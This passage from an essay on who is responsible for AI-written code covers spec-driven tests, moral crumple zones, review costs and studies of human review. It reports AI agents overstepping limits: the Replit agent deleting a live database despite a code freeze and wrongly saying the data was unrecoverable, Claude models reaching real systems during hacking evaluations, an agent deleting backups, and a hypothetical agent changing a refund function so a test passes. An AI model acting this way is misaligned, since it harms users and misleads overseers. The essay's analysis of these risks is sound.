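Defenders of unread code can accept the objection about shared mistakes and try to reduce them. In *I No Longer Read My Agents' Code*, Bouchery (2026) relies on the specification, an approach he tried for some months on a real project. Before any code exists, an agent uses each specification to write tests in ordinary language, including as many unusual cases as it can find. The agent later turns these tests into a script that queries the program without involving a model, so the model can't invent a passing result. Bouchery concedes that the result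 is only as reliable as the test.

This would probably prevent the original €24.30 test, because the refund policy states what the customer should get and there is no faulty code for the agent to copy. Zhao and colleagues got only a modest improvement from working in a similar order, but in their experiment the model wrote the description. A policy written by the shop's staff is more independent of the model. It can still be ambiguous, and an agent that misreads a clause while writing the tests may misread it again while writing the function. Because the tests are in ordinary language, the person who wrote the policy could read them and notice the mistake, which few people in a finance department could do with code.

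Using a different model for the tests also lowers s, as long as the two models make different mistakes. The research on correlated errors that Tan cites suggests that they often make the same ones. If two models work out the eighty refunds separately and differ on three, the tester knows to check those three against the policy first. Their agreement on the other 77 is less informative, because both models may have made the same mistake.

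People can also supply some of the answers themselves. Seemann suggested that a person write the tests and the model write the code, though he doubted that many would, since most programmers dislike writing tests. Uberto Barbini, an author whom Minudel quotes, uses a lighter version. He has agents write a few acceptance tests, which exercise the whole program as a user would, alongside the plan and before the code, to see whether the agents have understood the work.

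The shop's tester could do this in a few minutes. She uses the policy to work out the refunds for five typical returns, then checks whether the agent's function gives the same amounts. If one of the returns is a discounted item, the function refunds too little and she has found the fault without reading the code. Five examples won't cover a gift voucher or a return after a price change unless she thinks to include them, so she still needs to know the business well enough to choose the right examples.

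### Keeping ownership without reading everything

A programmer who relies on automated checks instead of reading the code can still take responsibility for the result. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) analysed what four well-known programmers had written about their use of agents in 2025. All four held that they couldn't delegate responsibility for the outcome to the agent, even if it had written the code, but they described different ways of meeting that responsibility.

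| Programmer | How he keeps ownership |
|---|---|
| Armin Ronacher | It stays with him regardless of AI authorship |
| Simon Willison | He delivers code that he has proven to work |
| Mitchell Hashimoto | He makes a final judgement before shipping |
| Peter Steinberger | He looks after the architecture and verifies selectively |

Steinberger is the closest of the four to Martin. He accepts full accountability for code that he checks only in part. This is consistent with what Bach and colleagues require of an operator, provided his selective checks are good enough to reveal a failure. The study can't show whether they are, because Ververs and colleagues examined what the four men wrote and didn't count the faults in their software. They also chose people with established reputations, who have more to lose than most by disowning their work.

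In August and September 2026 the researchers surveyed a wider group and kept 242 responses. Users and non-users of coding agents overwhelmingly agreed that developers must be held accountable for an agent's mistakes. The sample isn't representative, and 63% of those who named a country worked in Germany. But the result suggests that programmers who let agents do more of the work generally don't want less responsibility for it.

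Seemann expects courts to hold developers responsible for software they approve, even if a model wrote the code. He imagines a developer telling a judge that the model wrote the bug, and the judge asking whether the developer signed off on the release.

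## The view that a supervisor without real control should not carry the blame

The judge in Seemann's example asks only whether the developer signed off on the release. A developer might have to answer yes even if he had ten minutes to review the software and no authority to stop the release. Some researchers think it would be unfair to blame him, and they worry that automation will put more people in his position.

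The anthropologist Madeleine Elish gave this worry its best-known name in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone is a person who protects an automated system's reputation by absorbing the blame when it fails, despite having had only limited control over it. Elish says this can happen by accident or on purpose, and she means more than ordinary scapegoating. If people believe that the technology works, the operator nearest to it seems to be the only possible cause of the failure.

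### Three Mile Island

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off some of the water that cooled the reactor. The reactor shut itself down, as designed. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and stuck open, so cooling water drained out. Backup systems started automatically, but someone had left a valve closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed it.

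The control room also had no direct gauge for the cooling water level. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the remaining backup pumps. For more than 16 hours the reactor got too little cooling, and over a third of the core melted.

On 11 April, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident "primarily on human error". A presidential commission wrote that it would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". Elish agrees that the operators made things worse, but she objects to stopping the explanation there. The managers had known about the clogging for weeks but kept the plant running, and they had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. The designers had left out the gauge. The managers and designers had some control over the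 accident, and more time to think than the operators did that morning.

A green test report can mislead a release manager much as the full tank misled the operators. But the person at the controls doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine to give several patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer took the blame. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after inquiries had found the cause, and that the technicians could not see the malfunction. She expects moral crumple zones mainly in the days after a widely reported accident. Her cases illustrate how blame can be misplaced, but they can't show how often this happens.

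### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the car made a mistake. The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

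| Seconds before impact | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | Classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and each change discards the record of her movement | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Software predicts a collision and holds back the brakes for one second, with no alert | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
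| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the car starts to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Still in control | Starts to steer left, which switches the system off |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start reacting, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, and records show that her account was streaming a television show throughout.

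Uber had made several decisions that left the operator as the main safeguard. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It had turned off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking during self-driving, because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve for no reason.

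Uber also had reason to know that its drivers didn't always watch the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy, fired nine and retrained the rest. Its cameras recorded the drivers, but it rarely checked the footage, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had watched Vasquez's before the crash.

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another Arizona county. Sheila Polk (2019), that county's attorney, found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She gave no reasons in her letter, which she wrote eight months before the NTSB adopted its report. The local office then took the case back and, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and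 the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family.

NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that the prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez, the driver, had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer told the judge that, with one person per car, such a crash was bound to happen eventually. Her lawyers also said that a show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone. If so, some of the distraction came from her job.

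The Tempe crash is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone. Vasquez could see the road, had trained for this situation, and had time to brake, so it isn't clear that she took blame for something outside her control. The case better supports the other half of Elish's argument, that focusing on the operator draws attention away from people who had as much control. The NTSB called Vasquez's inattention the probable cause, but it also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Uber paid a settlement and stopped testing for nine months, but only Vasquez faced criminal charges.

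### A job that people do badly

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. A designer who tries to remove the operator still leaves the operator whatever tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate. She noted that these can be an arbitrary collection, with little support for doing them. One is monitoring the automatic system. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the irony that a company installs the system because it is cheaper or more reliable than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it works.

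Bainbridge drew on research showing that even a motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. She also warned that operators lose the skill to take over if they seldom use it. Elish sees this loss of skill in the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disengaged, leaving control to two young pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. One of them raised the nose when he needed to lower it.

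Vasquez's show was already playing when her car reached the public road, so she didn't lose concentration gradually during that trip. But she had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. The NTSB treats her distraction as typical of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails.

Programmers may be moving into a job like the safety driver's. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, want reviewers to become "supervisory operators" of agents, with people keeping the key decisions. A tester has one big advantage over a safety driver, because she can take a break or ask a colleague about the refund policy before deciding whether to approve a test. She loses much of that advantage if she has to approve hundreds of tests in a day and nearly all of them are right.

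Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that call for human oversight of algorithms in government. It argues that people can't perform the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies do harm by making faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by saying that an official makes the final decision. If the official nearly always follows the algorithm, the public gets little protection, and the agency and the supplier can blame the official.

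Green would make the institution justify the system instead. Before adopting it, an agency would have to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public could object. The shop could do something similar on a small scale by putting ten wrong expected values into a batch of generated tests and counting how many a tester finds in an afternoon. If she finds two, the rule that "a human approves every test" is no reason to trust the batch.

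Green's argument is about decisions such as who gets bail or benefits, where the person affected may have little chance to correct an error. Refund tests are easier to recheck later. Poor oversight may also be better than none, if reviewers catch some errors and nobody relaxes other safeguards because the reviewers are there. Uber relaxed its other safeguards while a human driver remained in the car.

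### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person can be blamed only if he had enough control to affect what happened and knew, or was in a position to know, what he was doing. Both conditions go back to Aristotle, who excused acts done under compulsion or in ignorance, unless the ignorance was the person's own fault, as when he was drunk.

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that when a learning machine causes harm, there may be nobody who meets the conditions for responsibility. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine can predict how it will behave, and the operator is responsible for using it as the manual says. But a learning machine's behavior depends partly on its experience after it leaves the factory, so the manufacturer can't predict it and the operator can't fully control it. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines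 or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility don't cover some of the harm they cause.

A responsibility gap exists when no one deserves the blame for a failure. It can lead to a moral crumple zone, where someone gets blame he doesn't deserve, because people who want someone to blame may settle for whoever was closest to the failure.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that the gap does not exist because moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of technology and may even extend to the machines themselves. One can reject the gap without holding machines responsible. Although no one could have predicted that a model would write a test expecting €24.30, anyone who knows these tools could predict that some of the tests will copy faults from the code, and a company that uses the tools without a safeguard can be held responsible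 for that decision. Matthias's argument is most convincing where even the kind of failure was unforeseeable, which is rarely true of wrong expected values.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven try to prevent responsibility gaps by design. Their *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) sets two conditions. "Tracking" requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. "Tracing" requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

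Tracking failed in Tempe. Uber's engineers presumably wanted the car to stop for pedestrians, but the software couldn't assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, and it kept discarding the evidence that Herzberg was moving. Tracing arguably succeeded in part, since Vasquez had been trained on the car's limitations and knew her role. A company can therefore have someone to hold responsible without having the car under meaningful control.

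For the refund tests, tracking fails if the model takes the expected amounts from the code instead of the refund policy. Tracing requires someone who knows that the tool can copy faults and who accepts the consequences of using it. That could be the manager who chose the tool rather than the person who clicks "approve".

### Four hundred tests by six o'clock

At one in the afternoon, the shop's manager asks the tester to approve 400 generated tests by six, when the new version goes out. One of the tests has the wrong expected refund, €24.30 instead of €27. The tester has 45 seconds per test, but if working out one refund from the policy takes five minutes, checking all 400 would take more than 33 hours. She can properly check only 60 by six, and if she picks them at random, she has a 15% chance of checking the faulty one.

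Suppose first that the reviewer has a week, knows the policy and can reject anything. If she gets bored partway through and approves the rest unread, she is accountable for that. The manager is accountable for relying on one person's check, and the tool's supplier is accountable for its claims about the tool and for any serious defects it knew about and did not disclose.

With only the afternoon, she can check the 60 tests that involve the most money and tell the manager that no one has read the other 340. If the bad test is among the 340, she answers for how she chose the 60 and for the accuracy of what she told him. The manager has to explain the decision to release anyway. The supplier's position doesn't change unless it advertised that one person could review 400 tests in an afternoon.

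False information from the supplier can shift more of the blame to it. Suppose the tool displays "400 tests verified against requirements" when it has read only the code. The tester relies on this and spends her afternoon looking for missing tests instead of wrong amounts. The supplier is responsible for the false statement. If the supplier explained in the manual that the tests came from the code, and the manager read this but didn't tell her, he is responsible for not telling her. She is responsible for the mistake only if she had reason to doubt the display, for instance because she had already found a wrong amount.

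Suppose the manager gives the job to a new colleague who has only tested page layouts. Extra time would hardly help him, because he could spend a week confirming that the tests agree with the faulty code. The manager is accountable for choosing him. The colleague should say that he isn't qualified, but he may not know enough about discounts to realise it. The supplier is also accountable if it sold the tool as one that lets anybody approve tests.

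In the final case, the experienced tester no longer has the power to refuse. At four o'clock she finds the bad test and asks for three more days. The manager tells her to approve everything, and the release system will ship at six whatever she clicks. She knows more about the problem than anyone else but can't prevent it herself. She is accountable for telling the manager plainly what she found, and for telling someone above him if the possible harm is serious. He is accountable for the release, including the €24.30 test. The supplier is still accountable for its claims and for defects it concealed, but not for a fault that the shop knew about and shipped.

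If she lacks the time, expertise, information and power, she is a supervisor in name only. She still owes an explanation of what she did, but it makes no sense to ask her to justify 400 tests that she couldn't have checked. Blaming her for them would shift blame away from both the tool and the manager who set the deadline.

### The case for blaming the person who signed

A critic of this view can reply that the tester was not that helpless. By clicking "approve", she told other people that she had checked the tests, and they relied on it. If she hadn't, she misled them, however little time she had. She could have written "I checked 60 of 400" in a minute. Competent professionals are supposed to know the limits of their work, and her ignorance of the other 340 tests was the kind Aristotle didn't excuse, because she knew she hadn't read them.

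That reply is convincing when somebody knowingly signs for work she hasn't done. It also applies to Vasquez, who couldn't have redesigned the car's brakes but could have put her phone away. It is much less convincing when someone checks carefully but misses one error after three hours of correct tests. She didn't choose to stop noticing errors, and may not have realised she had. The Arizona State Law Journal asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in a situation like Vasquez's. An attentive driver in Tempe would have had a few seconds to react, but a rule for supervisors also has to cover systems that allow less time than people need.

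A tester on a temporary contract may lose her job if she holds up a release by refusing approval, while a senior colleague might only have an awkward conversation. That risk can reduce how much blame she deserves for a false approval, but the approval is still false. Reporting the limits of the check is usually less risky than refusing, so it is fair to expect it of more people.

Blaming the reviewer doesn't excuse her manager. If she signs for tests she never read, and he set a deadline that made reading them impossible, both acted badly. He may deserve more of the blame because he could have changed the deadline.

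The shop can make honest reporting easier by adding a box to its approval form where the tester records how many tests she checked and how. A form with only "approve" and "reject" buttons pushes a tester who has checked 60 of the tests toward overstating her work or blocking the release. With the box, she could report what she did, and the manager couldn't later claim that he thought she had read all the tests.

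## Can the stakes be known in advance?

When the tester had one afternoon for 400 tests, she could check the 60 that involved the most money. The review-cost rule requires a similar judgement, because someone has to estimate the loss, L, before any error happens. If people often get L badly wrong, a team that matches review to the stakes will skip some of the reviews it needs most.

An estimate that the stakes are low can be wrong in four ways. Someone may reuse the output for something more important. Individually minor errors may add up. The user may be mistaken about the environment, as when a test system turns out to be connected to the live one. Or an agent may do more than the task required.

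### A throwaway script that stays

James Bach considers it fairly safe to have a model make throwaway tools, and the shop's log-search script looks like one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it misses failed payments, a review would catch this 80% of the time, and the mistake would waste €20 of the tester's time. Review would then prevent an average loss of 0.2 × 0.8 × €20 = €3.20. Testing the script properly would cost €60, so the tester skips it.

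But she leaves the script in a shared folder. The next spring, the finance director has to decide whether to keep the shop's payment provider, and a colleague runs the script on a year of logs. It skips lines in an unusual format and finds hardly any failures, so the shop keeps a provider that costs it €100,000 in lost sales. If the chance of such a reuse was only 2%, the review would have prevented a further average loss of

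0.2 × 0.8 × 0.02 × €100,000 = **€320**

That makes the review worth more than five times its cost. It would have paid for itself even if the chance of reuse had been only one in 280. The tester's €20 was a fair estimate for that week, but she didn't account for later use. Deleting the script on Friday would have prevented the reuse, although someone could still put her report that no payments failed into a presentation.

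Almost any output has some chance of mattering later, and few people can tell a 2% chance from a 0.2% one. If any such chance required a review, there would be little point in making throwaway tools. The tester can instead postpone the review by writing at the top of the script that a language model wrote it and nobody has reviewed it, so a colleague who wants to use it for something important knows to test it first. The average costs below include the review and any remaining losses.

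| What the tester does | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Leaves the script unreviewed and unlabelled | €404.00 |
| Reviews it now | €140.80 |
| Labels it, and the colleague reviews it before the €100,000 decision | €85.20 |

Labelling is cheapest because 98 times out of 100 no review is needed. It works only if the colleague reads the label and reassesses the stakes for the new use. If that happens less than about 83% of the time, reviewing the script now is cheaper.

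### Small errors in large numbers

Some failures come from a combination of changes that each looked harmless. *AI code quality* (Hall, 2026) describes two such changes that an agent might make. One repeats a failed payment request without the key that would identify it as a repeat. The other gets a slow database query past the tests by using an imitation database. If the slow query runs just after the shop has charged a customer's card, the website times out and repeats the request, and the customer pays twice.

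Hall wants every change to come with answers to three questions: what behavior changed, what happens if something the code depends on is slow or unavailable, and how the team will notice and reverse a mistake. Answering the second question could expose the double charge, which a reviewer might miss when looking at either change alone.

A large number of changes doesn't by itself make the review-cost rule wrong. Suppose agents make 500 changes a month, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a €20,000 loss. Reviewing a change costs €30 and catches 60% of these errors, so each review prevents an average of €12 in losses. Reviewing all 500 would cost €15,000 and prevent €6,000 in losses, so skipping the reviews is still cheaper. But the shop should then expect to lose €20,000 about every two months, and a manager who rated the risk of each change as negligible may not have planned for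 that loss.

The rule gives the wrong answer if it leaves out errors that combine, or if someone enters the loss from a single case when the same mistake will happen thousands of times. *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* (Spinellis, 2026) warns that agents can quickly turn a small misunderstanding into thousands of consistent errors. The refund fault, for example, looks trivial if someone counts only one customer's €2.70.

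Even changes that pass the usual checks go wrong fairly often. *RippleGUItester* (2026) examined 97,347 changes merged into Firefox between May 2019 and January 2025 and found that 12.2% introduced new bugs despite automated tests and code review. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports that about 5% of changes to the live system at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, led to incidents that required formal investigation. The figures measure different things, and neither separates model-written changes from the rest. Still, a team shouldn't assume that a change carries almost no risk just because it is routine and has passed its tests.

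### Tests connected to real systems

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs programs from plain-language requests. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the app's live database after nine days, including records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. SaaStr had never imagined that the preview version of the app used the same database as the live one. Anyone rating the risk of an experiment in the preview would have assumed it could damage only test data.

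The agent then wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data. Lemkin seems to have believed this, although The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. The rollback worked, so SaaStr had misjudged the stakes twice, first by thinking the agent couldn't reach the live data and then by thinking the loss was permanent.

Replit responded by giving each app separate development and live databases and, by default, keeping the agent away from the live one. SaaStr says this would have prevented the deletion. The separation still depends on how the user set up the app. Replit warns in its documentation that an app may use another database that its owner has connected, and suggests asking the agent which one the code reads. To check without relying on the agent, a user can add an invented customer in the preview and see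 whether it appears in the live app.

A company with far more expertise made a similar mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking ability. The instructions described the test environment as a simulation without internet access. It did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that provided the environment, and neither company knew. The earliest incident was in April. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic says that a test environment containing only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk".

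Reading samples of the models' output would have been a poor way to discover the mistake. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and only six were part of the incidents. Someone who read 100 runs at random would have had less than a one in 200 chance of seeing any of the six. Checking the test machines for internet access would have been much quicker, and Anthropic lists careful checks of this kind among the measures that could have helped. When the stakes are rated low because the tests are contained, it makes sense to test the containment first.

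### An agent that does more than the task

SaaStr had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program. It repeatedly instructed the agent to observe the freeze, including eleven warnings in capital letters, but the agent kept making changes. An instruction may make a forbidden action less likely, but the agent can still carry it out. SaaStr says Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. Replit has since announced a mode for planning without making changes, though SaaStr doubts that this truly enforces one either.

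The shop could have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the tester asks an agent to fix a failing refund test, which seems minor, and the agent makes the test pass by changing the refund function. She judged the stakes by what she asked for, but the possible harm depended on what the agent had permission to change. Her estimate of L should cover everything the agent can reach.

The most direct remedy is to limit that access. If the agent can edit only test files, it can't change the refund function to make the test pass. Spinellis recommends giving an agent only the authority it needs. Hall says that agents used in development don't need the passwords to live systems. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Lemkin also warned users to be completely sure what data an agent can touch.

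Limiting access also protects a user who is wrong about the surroundings, if the limits work. It does nothing about reuse, and little about errors in work the agent is allowed to do. An agent that can edit only test files can still write the €24.30 test.

Making changes reversible also keeps the stakes low. If the team can undo a change, the loss is limited to the harm done before someone notices and the work of restoring the previous state. This helps when an agent exceeds its task, when the user is wrong about the surrounding system, or when someone notices small errors before they add up.

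A backup doesn't make a deletion reversible if the agent can delete the backup too. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, lifeof_jer describes a coding agent that deleted a company's live database and the backups of its storage volume in nine seconds, with a single request to the hosting provider. This is an angry customer's account of two suppliers' products, but other companies can check for the weakness it describes. Hall recommends rehearsing the recovery before any deployment that changes stored data. SaaStr would have learned from a rehearsal that its rollback worked.

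Some consequences remain after the software is restored. The shop can restore an old refund function in a minute, but it can't recover the sales it lost because of the log-search script or take back customers' personal data once a stranger has copied it.

### How consistently people rate risk

These remedies would matter less if people judged stakes well. The closest studies concern other kinds of risk, and their results aren't reassuring.

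Security specialists use a standard scoring system called CVSS to rate the severity of vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), 59 people rated the same vulnerabilities again after nine months, and 68% of them changed a severity rating. Most participants in the main study considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful. The repeated ratings measure consistency rather than accuracy, but if one person gives the same flaw two different severities, at least one must be wrong. A tester deciding whether a script matters usually has no scoring system.

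Experience of a problem may affect how seriously people take it. Murakami, Tsunoda and Campos (2022), in *Analyzing and Calibrating Risk Assessment by Software Developers*, asked 69 professionals at a Japanese software conference to rate the impact of two problems on a scale from 1 to 10. People who had rarely experienced a lack of commitment from users rated its impact at 6.4 on average, while those who had experienced it often rated it at 8.6. For poor staffing, there was no significant difference. Years in the profession made hardly any difference to either rating.

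These were risks to whole projects, with no known correct answer. People who often meet a problem may also work where it does the most damage. Still, the results give a reason not to assume that years of experience alone make a senior tester a better judge of the stakes. If she has never seen a wrong refund reach thousands of customers, she may underrate that risk too.

*I still care about the code* (2025), an article by a Thoughtworks technologist, describes work with generative AI as "constant risk assessment" and suggests asking at what point you would be comfortable deploying a change of 1,000 or 5,000 lines if you were on call for the application. This question might help because it makes the person rating the risk imagine having to deal with the failure.

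### Rating changes by machine

Some large companies now have software rate the risk of each change. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes an unnamed company that used to forbid all changes during major sales periods such as the holidays. The company has moved toward a system that weighs the risk of changes against the productivity lost by blocking them.

Meta uses a similar rating to decide which changes people need to review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents in the live system. A flagged change would then be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, but the score would still miss 40% of the harmful changes. A score like this is useful for deciding what to review first, but it doesn't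 show that the unflagged changes are safe.

Meta's system, RADAR, combines the score with a model's review and automatic checks, and it can approve some changes without human review. It has put more than 331,000 changes into Meta's code. The changes it reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and engineers reversed them a third as often. This suggests RADAR can identify low-risk changes, but it doesn't show that human review would have added nothing, because RADAR selects changes that were already less likely to cause trouble.

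RADAR also reassesses its ratings. Meta's coding agent follows sets of instructions called runbooks, each for one kind of change. RADAR approves a runbook's changes without human review only after the runbook has gone 60 days with no incidents, few reversals and few rejections by people. Each runbook has a daily limit on the changes it can make, and Meta can permanently block a runbook that has caused an incident. RADAR also excludes runbooks with words such as "test" in their names, so that agents don't change the test infrastructure without human oversight.

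This kind of reassessment can reveal that small errors are adding up, or that an agent has started to do more than its task. It works only if the harm becomes visible in time. The shop's first complaint about a €24.30 refund came after three months, so a 60-day record would have shown nothing wrong.

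## Does human review find the errors?

Even if the shop has estimated the stakes correctly, whether a review is worth its cost depends on *d*, the chance that the reviewer catches an error. The value of 0.6 used for the refund tests was invented. Measuring *d* requires knowing which errors were there to find. Nobody knows this in real projects, so researchers mostly count what is easier to see, such as how many changes were reviewed, how many comments reviewers wrote and how often a team later undid a change. Experimenters can plant errors and count how many go unnoticed, but they usually give people simpler tasks than reviewing software.

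### Before language models

Code review is much older than language models. Michael Fagan described formal inspections of designs and code in 1976, and most teams now use a lighter version, where a colleague checks a proposed change in an online tool. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) summarises the research from before language models. Review demanded a lot of concentration, and the number of defects reviewers found depended on the size of the change, how scattered it was and how the tool presented it. Teams also used review to spread knowledge, train newcomers and keep track of each other's work.

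The value of code review for finding bugs was in dispute before language models began writing code. In 2014, McIntosh and colleagues linked review to software quality in three open-source projects, although a project with careful reviewers may also be careful in other ways. A year later, Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford published *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*. Bacchelli and Bird had found in 2013 that reviewers struggled most with understanding the change in front of them, even though they could ask the colleague who wrote it.

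### What developers who use agents report

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, recruited in August and September 2026 through social media and the research platform Prolific. Half said they require additional human review for high-risk changes. Most (69%) agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents generate, and only 20% log or audit what their agents do.

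About half of respondents found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 55% found large changes hard to review. To avoid the time a rewrite would take, half sometimes approve code without completely understanding it. And 46% worried that they might have to answer for code they only partly understood or no longer saw as their own.

The survey also suggests that supervision depends more on the developer than on the type of work. Developers rated how much independence they give an agent in each of 11 activities, such as planning, testing and security. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. So the same eighty refund tests might get close attention from one tester and very little from another. Testing was the activity in which most developers (53%) gave agents a lot of independence.

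Wu and colleagues compared two kinds of checking. In code review, a developer reads the code an agent wrote. In action approval, the agent stops to ask for permission to do something, such as run a command or open a file of passwords, and the developer allows or refuses it. Of the 105 developers who said they carefully review most or all generated code, 61% often approve at least one kind of action without looking closely. Among the other developers, the figure was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

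An agent's actions can do damage that never appears in the code. A tester could work out every refund in a generated test file and still have approved a command that wiped the customer database. Knowing about such accidents doesn't seem to make people more careful. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many problems they hear about and how many actions they approve. For six of the seven kinds of action, developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving without close review more often than other developers did.

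The survey is good evidence that many people who use agents find review difficult, but it can't show how many errors they miss. The respondents were volunteers, nearly two-thirds lived in the United States, and nobody observed their work. Quick approval can also be reasonable if the command is familiar and harmless.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses company records, which can show what reviewers did rather than what they remember doing. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues can examine before they join the main code) at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year, measured by the number of pull requests merged per engineer.

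The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
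| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, but silently approved about twice as many afterward. A silent approval leaves no evidence of what the reviewer checked. The reviewer may have read the change closely and found nothing to say, but many of these reviewers had twice as much to read.

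People reviewed a smaller share of all changes because there were so many more of them, not because they neglected the AI-written ones in particular. By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's "created by AI" label. He and colleagues compared labelled and unlabelled changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. People were about equally likely to review both, but they wrote about 9% more comments on the labelled ones, which took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge.

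Faros AI's figures on changes merged without review are consistent with this, but they are weak additional evidence because they come from a vendor. He and colleagues studied only one company, which supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. Because the company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had many new projects, they call their estimates an upper bound. That is reasonable for the gain in output, but human review might fall further at a company with fewer reviewers available.

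### What a flat revert rate can show

The share of the company's pull requests that reverted an earlier one fell slightly, whereas one might expect it to rise if reviewers were letting many more errors through. Authors were also not especially likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix in the same project within 7 or 14 days. The share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues treat as essentially flat, but the merge rate is a weak measure of quality once reviewers have become more lenient.

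The flat revert rate is evidence against a sudden wave of quickly noticed failures, but it is much weaker evidence that review still works. A team reverts a change only if someone notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo it instead of writing a fix. The €24.30 test went unnoticed for three months. In the invented example below, output triples and review becomes half as effective.

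| Per month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Changes with a serious error (2%) | 20 | 60 |
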